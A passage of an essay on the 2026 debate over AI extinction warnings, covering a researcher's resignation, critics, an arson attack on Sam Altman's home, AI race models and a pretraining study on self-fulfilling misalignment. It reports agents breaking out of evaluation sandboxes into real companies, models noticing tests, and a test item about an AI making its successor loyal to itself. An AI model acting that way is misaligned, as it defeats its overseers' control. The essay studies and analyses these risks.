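These critics mostly wanted evidence of wrongdoing, and Coxon had little. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This weakens his statement that neither company is acting responsibly, unless one thinks, as he seems to, that joining the race is irresponsible in itself. It doesn't weaken his claim about what people in the companies believe, which three of Anthropic's current safety researchers publicly backed. One of them,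 Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon did cite incidents, so the complaint that there was none to point to is only half right. He told Axios that recent security incidents at AI companies had shown the danger, and that models can now detect when people are testing them. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more specific statement from Marks, that models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. One of those companies was the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents are good evidence that developers can't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence that a future model will kill everyone, and the posts did little to connect the two.

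Coxon also seems to have proposed at least one remedy. NDTV quotes a line, apparently his, saying that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* found his argument more specific than the summaries of it. In that account, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, rather than fake, given the pressure on the people doing it, who see the hazards but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

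Forlini didn't dismiss him entirely. She thought a warning without much detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything first. That is plausible, and Hubinger and Marks had spoken up within hours. But a legislator who wants to act needs to know what to forbid, and a sentence about hacked companies is more useful for that than one about extinction.

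### Other people fill in the story

Gary Marcus had attacked *AI 2027* for its improbable steps, but he criticized Coxon for giving none. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every human, and that Coxon had not described one. He didn't think anyone else had described one with any sophistication.

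Marcus then supplied an argument for Coxon, presuming that he was relying on something like Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and criticized the book's account of the extinction as weak and unconvincing. Coxon may well agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, but he hadn't said so. Other writers also supplied the missing details. Axios, having called the warnings vague, published an article headed "Here's how AI could kill us all". In November the blogger Alex Wennerberg illustrated the researchers' fears with the biological weapons from *AI 2027*.

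So Coxon faced the same double bind over detail as Yudkowsky and Soares, even though he left out the scenario. His readers still wanted to know how the catastrophe would happen, and some judged his warning by a scenario he hadn't described.

Marcus was fairer to Coxon than most. He rejected an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative, and called it absurd to describe someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee. He thought Coxon was a good witness to what people at the companies think, but that neither Coxon nor those people had much expertise about how the world works outside their field. Someone who trains AI models knows more than most people about how fast the models are improving, but may know no more than anyone else about whether humanity could survive a war with them.

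### A story that suits the industry

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In his view, the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding, and danger is part of the myth because only a work of genius could be so dangerous. Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the warnings came from. He describes the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asking Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. When Hinton called it "not unreasonable", she could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

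Ball is right that an interviewer should have had a second question ready. But the AI doom story is older than the companies he blames for it. He mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, traces the belief among AI researchers to the mid-2000s. The industry may have found the story useful later, but that is different from creating it.

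A more cynical version is that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only they could afford to comply with. Coxon anticipated this accusation and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their stock, and he left after four. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have given up a lot of money, though he kept his OpenAI stock. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence about the motives of executives who stayed. It is also unclear whether such warnings attract investment. AI stocks fell in the days after Coxon's post.

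Natasha Lennard of The Intercept argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms AI is already causing. She has in mind data centres and the use of AI in war. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings arrived just as people of all political persuasions were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

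Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out much public concern about present harms. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area, a higher share than opposed a nuclear plant. Lichtenberg thinks this hostility helped Coxon's warning to spread. If so, present harms were drawing attention to the distant one. But opinion polls can't show what newspapers and legislators would otherwise have done with their time, which is Lennard's concern. Experiments have tested the distraction claim more directly.

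### Too calm to be believed

Many people objected less to what Hubinger said than to how he said it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wrote that Hubinger reported the possible end of humanity like "a fun little factoid", as if he were mentioning that many Anthropic employees enjoy the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. By contrast, Wennerberg complained that Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, qualified his claim so heavily that a reader could miss it. Shlegeris had written in November that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that AI misalignment would disrupt ordinary life within a year, because people would be dead or enslaved or caught up in the damage. Joe Bernstein, a reporter at The New York Times, wondered what sort of mind would expect the apocalypse and respond with a long, carefully worded post.

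James Newman had said much the same of Herman Kahn in 1961, when he wrote that no one could think like this. But Newman took Kahn's calm to show that he didn't care about the dead, while Hubinger's critics thought Hubinger's calm showed that he didn't believe what he was saying, or at least couldn't have taken it in.

Calm is weak evidence of disbelief. People get used to almost anything, and some of these researchers have lived with the idea for twenty years. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still expects to need a job and a pension. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, and thinks they have trained themselves to stay calm because they take the problem seriously. He also suspects them of secretly enjoying the apocalypse. That may be true of some, but, as Kahn argued about surgeons, private motives don't show whether the work is sound.

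Kahn's defence of detachment works for Hubinger's research, which would not improve if he panicked, but it works less well for a post to millions of strangers, some of whom were hearing for the first time that they might be dead within ten years. Even a surgeon who is calm while operating doesn't announce a diagnosis with an exclamation mark. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation because Hubinger works for a company that is trying to build the thing he fears.

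Coxon himself described how Anthropic's employees answer this. They think somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that no rival will be as careful. If they are right, staying may be the responsible choice. No amount of visible anguish would excuse it if they are wrong, and readers can't tell from the tone of a post whether they are.

People who act frightened aren't received much better. Wennerberg points out that nobody doubts the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters, whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, but that they seem to have been "driven a little bit mad". According to Goedecke, some readers thought Coxon's claim about the researchers' beliefs must be false, because anyone who really held them would be bombing data centres instead of posting on social media. Prosecutors say one man had done something close to that five months earlier.

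### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to an outside gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) says police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives, listed names and addresses, and referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

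Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and separate federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (AP, 2026), and a judge ordered him held until trial. Both cases were still pending at a hearing on 8 July, when the judge set a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

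Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that others immediately pointed out that AI executives talk the same way. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In response, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted his 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

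Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed anti-AI groups for years, made the charge more carefully. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports her argument that hearing extinction is imminent can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, "even without explicit calls for violence". She could also point to an earlier case from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and that it has always been nonviolent.

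Moreno-Gama had limited contact with both of the main protest groups. He posted 34 messages in two years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. One said, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that peaceful movements prevent attacks like this one, because without them frightened people would act alone and nobody would urge restraint. The episode on Stop AI's forum gives that argument only modest support, because he left when someone did urge restraint.

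If the document is his, Moreno-Gama evidently took his reasons from warnings of extinction. The claim that those warnings made him violent is much harder to support. Many people have heard the same warnings and attacked no one, and a man in acute psychosis might have fixed on something else. People have also turned violent over AI without any thought of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

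Even so, the belief that everyone is about to die can seem to justify nearly anything, more so than a concern about electricity bills. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame AI safety researchers for the attack, but said that preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort" because people can misread arguments about such high stakes. That effort could include explaining why violence wouldn't work. Killing one chief executive would not stop the other companies, and would probably discredit everyone who wants them to slow down.

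Weiss-Blatt blames the repeated claim that the end is near, not detailed accounts of how it would come. *AI 2027*, one such account, at least includes a version in which humanity survives because a committee votes to slow down, not because anyone resorts to violence.

### The calls for a slowdown

Altman's own rhetoric soon escalated again. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, he, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all urged a slowdown in AI development. According to Lennard, they said the technology might become too powerful too soon and threaten humanity's existence.

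It is tempting to credit Coxon, but people at the companies had been calling for a slower pace since the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a letter asking for tools to pace AI development |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours a voluntary slowdown and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger agrees with him |
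| 11 September | News reports say OpenAI is considering a slowdown |
| By 14 September | Altman, Amodei and Musk urge one |

The reports of 11 September gave a different cause. *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (Valbuena Larrota, 2026) describes a leak from a meeting between Altman and some of his employees. OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced systems, and wanted other companies to do the same, because autonomous agents had got past its barriers and entered an outside website without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated such incidents. Yet on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

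Coxon's posts may have affected the timing, since it is easier for a chief executive to call for a slowdown when people are already discussing one. Their effect on politicians is clearer. According to Lichtenberg, within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban developing "out-of-control" models. None of the earlier resignations had drawn a similar political response. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, which would have to include the specifics that Coxon had left out.

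## Can AI catastrophe stories bring about what they describe?

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

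Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe may make governments and investors want powerful AI sooner, because a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds powerful enough to rule it. Kahn's critics made a similar charge about nuclear planning, and the imaginary missile gap did speed up an arms race. Language models add a possibility that Kahn never had to consider, because they learn from text that includes stories about AI and might learn to behave like the machines in them.

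### How talk could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worried that companies would cut corners on safety and that countries would be more likely to come into conflict. Talk can help create a race even if neither country wants one at the start. A country that hears its rival is racing has a reason to hurry, and when the rival sees it hurrying, the rival has a reason to hurry too.

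Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out mathematically why rivals might neglect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

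A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Both start at complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety level by 0.01, which would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. At an enmity of 1, winning is worth a full point more than losing, so the cut gains it 0.01. The cost is an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.005. So it makes the cut, and the other team does the same. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

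0.01 × *s* = 0.005

This happens at *s* = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a team would gain only 0.005 from its first cut in precautions, no more than it would lose, so both teams keep all their precautions.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
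|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely in every row, although the technology is the same. Race rhetoric could therefore be dangerous by itself if it convinces two rivals that losing would be as bad as extinction. The race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it suggests that publishing detailed accounts of who is ahead could add to the danger.

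Nobody has measured enmity between real companies or countries, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also assumes every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are. A team that thought a careless AI was harmless would drop all its precautions even if it felt very little enmity. A convincing story about extinction could correct that mistake and make the race safer, but a story about the horror of losing to China would make it more dangerous.

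### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told both kinds of story in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would decide which countries held power, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake once the Chinese Communist Party understood this. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China.

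Aschenbrenner also thought the danger of misaligned AI was a reason to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could give up part of its lead to spend more time on safety, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

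The race model partly supports him. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The trailing team could still win by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of getting 1 point. But letting the leader win gives it an 80% chance of getting half a point, so its expected score is 0.4 either way.

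A longer lead increases safety, as Aschenbrenner says, but by less if both sides believe that losing would be intolerable. A public call to spend a trillion dollars on beating China may also prompt China to spend more, which would shorten the lead.

Rendall and colleagues also object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that the American government would make safety an important goal once it had its lead. They question the second assumption most directly, pointing out that the Trump administration has said it wants dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

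### The race argument in Washington

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which quotes both documents, doubts that such a race was under way.

Politicians have mostly used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden companies with European-style rules. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

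A clearer example came in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine new models before their release. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said the United States was leading China and he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

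China may not have been the only reason for the delay. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes lobbying by the industry, and Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports, citing some sources, that several chief executives couldn't attend. Twelve days later Trump issued a version of the order. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) explains that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models. The episode shows that the race argument could help briefly delay even a voluntary safety measure.

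Trump repeated the argument in September, this time in response to warnings of catastrophe. He said "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. If he didn't believe the warnings, they can hardly have made him want to win.

### Did the competition come first?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accept the objection that people talk about an AI race because there is one. In 2018 they wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. China's government had published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm about losing a race began that year.

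But a country can be a world leader in AI without being first to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build such systems would need. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that concludes the real race is mainly between American companies.

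Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Transformer's article draws largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Rendall and colleagues, who also rely on his work, say only that China is not *obviously* racing, at least in public. On the other hand, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

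If China isn't racing to superintelligence, that counts against the strongest form of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. American politicians and executives have talked about a race since 2017, and this has not yet drawn China into one. It may still do so, as Rendall and colleagues fear. After the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would expect that effect, though this is only one person's account.

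The rhetoric has had more influence in the United States, and people who worried about catastrophe contributed to it. Under President Biden, some officials came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The same beliefs make extinction seem plausible. Transformer traces Biden's restrictions on chip exports partly to people from research groups concerned with AI risk, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded some of these groups.)

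Yet race rhetoric doesn't depend on those beliefs. Mark Zuckerberg was already using it in 2018, when he told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction, but the administration kept talking about a race, which it said America would win by selling its technology around the world.

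In a 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School, the historian Lawrence Freedman suggests that talk of an AI race persists because domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as any real geopolitical need. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the anthology's contributors think the race framing matters less for its accuracy than for its power to fulfil itself. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim, that AI companies would compete without the rhetoric but that it gives them and their political allies an argument against any rule that might slow them down.

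### Did the warnings make the companies rich?

In his reply to Coxon, Gary Marcus wrote that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful. He wrote that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, had already argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

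The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic gives Marcus some support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, had both warned publicly about superhuman AI. In a May 2015 email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Open Philanthropy, which focuses on global catastrophes, later gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because its fast progress alarmed them.

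So fear of AI helped bring founders to both companies and some money to OpenAI. It also added competitors. In the race model, with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's founders would presumably say that a more careful team makes the race safer. The model can't test this, because every team in it is equally willing to take risks.

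It is harder to blame the warnings for the billions. Microsoft's $13 billion is more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and most of it came after ChatGPT had shown investors that people wanted the product. Marcus's "every time" claim about timing also doesn't fit Coxon's warning, the most recent and most widely read. AI stocks fell in the days after it, although one week of share prices proves little. The *Nature* editorial's point about regulation also looks weaker, since Coxon's post led politicians to propose treaties and bans.

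People have made money more directly from the story of a race. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

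These examples suggest that investors and governments put up money more readily for a story in which they can win than for one in which everyone dies. They don't show that Aschenbrenner or Altman was insincere.

### Models that read about misaligned AI

A language model learns to predict how a text continues. When a company tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model draws on descriptions of AI assistants in its training data. If the AIs in that data often deceive people and resist being shut down, the model may treat this as normal behaviour for an AI. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

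Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes them small by current standards. They learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary web text.
- One read text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with evil machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents.
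- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs that behave well.

The invented documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Another AI had written the questions from published works on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question based on Agent-4, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

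The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. For the questions drawn from textbooks, Tice and colleagues wrote no matching documents, so these show whether the models had learned anything more general:

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
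| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Reading about AI clearly affected the answers, but the bad examples had much less effect than the good ones. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% looks more like random choice than a consistent tendency toward bad behaviour. The good examples produced a strong tendency toward good behaviour, which carried over to the textbook questions.

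The result for the filtered text suggests that ordinary discussion of AI makes models worse. But the filter removed dull articles about AI as well as frightening stories, so we can't tell from the improvement how much harm the stories did.

Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model first trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But in other versions of the experiment, where they added the bad examples later,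 some of the harm lasted.

These experiments have limits. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and tested it by having it choose between two written answers, which is very different from running a company's computers for a week. They also didn't use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

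### Should authors stop publishing such stories?

The study gives authors little reason not to publish catastrophe scenarios. The 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AIs were equivalent to more than 40,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens per 100,000-word novel. Training on them changed a small model's score on one set of questions by 6 points. A single new scenario is unlikely to have much effect by itself, although a famous one also inspires thousands of articles and arguments that models will be trained on.

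AI companies have better options than writers do, because they choose what their models learn from. They could filter stories about misaligned AI out of the training data and still leave them on the web. But in this study, adding good examples worked much better than filtering and was cheaper. Models that read the good examples only in the last 1% of their initial training chose the misaligned action 15% of the time after further training, compared with 13% for models that had read them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

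The good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it. A model trained on filtered text may never have seen that choice described. This suggests that writers can describe the danger in full and also show an AI that refuses to take part. A group called Hyperstition has collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, and Tice and colleagues used them in some of their experiments.

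Filtering may still be worthwhile for some technical details. A detailed account of how researchers monitor an AI's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching it, even if the same story includes a well-behaved character.

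## What experiments show about vivid detail

Since the 1950s, psychologists have been testing how people respond to frightening or detailed messages. Most of their experiments concern subjects like tooth decay, tennis and cable television rather than the end of the world, but they bear on the complaints that detail makes guesses look like findings, causes panic and distracts people from other harms.

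### Adding a cause to a forecast

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high. A second question to the forecasters, and one to 245 Canadian students, gave smaller differences in the same direction:

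| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil use: 0.22% | Sharp rise in oil prices and 30% fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing such a flood: 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version, just as readers of *AI 2027* don't also read a version without the story. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this design rules out the common excuse that people took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". Yudkowsky then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions. He later co-wrote the Sable story, though he doesn't offer it as a forecast.

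Tversky and Kahneman thought a causal link between two details led people to overestimate the chance that both were true. They tested this by asking 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at any age. Only 29% of another group made the same mistake when the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age. If catastrophe stories work the same way, a step that explains the next one will add more false plausibility than a detail unconnected to the rest of the story.

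The most famous of these problems is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who has taken part in antinuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer must be wrong, but 85% of the students chose it. When the researchers asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the second.

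The psychologist Ralph Hertwig objected that words like "probability" and "and" are ambiguous. He and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, and the error disappeared when the same people judged both descriptions. Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?*).

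A much larger replication settled part of the dispute by reproducing the Linda result. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) divided 1,032 Americans into groups and asked each group about one description. One group guessed that about 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while another guessed that about 19 were feminist bank tellers. Clearer wording made no difference. But a fitting detail doesn't always produce the error, which didn't appear for James, a college dropout with artistic parents. People guessed that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were Republicans and artists.

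### Leaving causes out

A conjunction error shows that two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the danger, or the others may have underestimated it because they hadn't thought of an invasion. In the second case, the detail was a useful reminder.

People overlook causes that nobody mentions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. One group saw the full diagram and put about 39% of failures under three of its headings and about 8% under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without those three headings. They should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

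Splitting an outcome into its causes has the opposite effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students at Stanford what share of American deaths had various causes:

| | Judged as one category | Sum of separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% |

More than 90% of Americans die of natural causes, so splitting up the category made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths but less accurate for accidents and murders. A list of the ways AI could kill everyone would probably raise people's estimates too, but the experiment can't show whether the higher estimates would be more accurate.

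Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual causes of an event, followed by "or any other", could lower people's estimates of its probability, apparently because they thought about the odd examples and neglected the ordinary ones. An author who illustrates the danger of AI with something as strange as a lethal artificial mosquito could likewise lead readers to think the danger less likely.

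### Imagining that it happens

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him better chances of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, asking students to also explain the imagined result made no difference.

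Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, tested the idea outside the laboratory. They told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. The second group liked the service more and thought they were more likely to subscribe. When the cable company later approached them, about 47% signed up, compared with about 20% of the first group. Cable television is pleasant to imagine and easy to buy, so the result applies more to advertising than to catastrophe.

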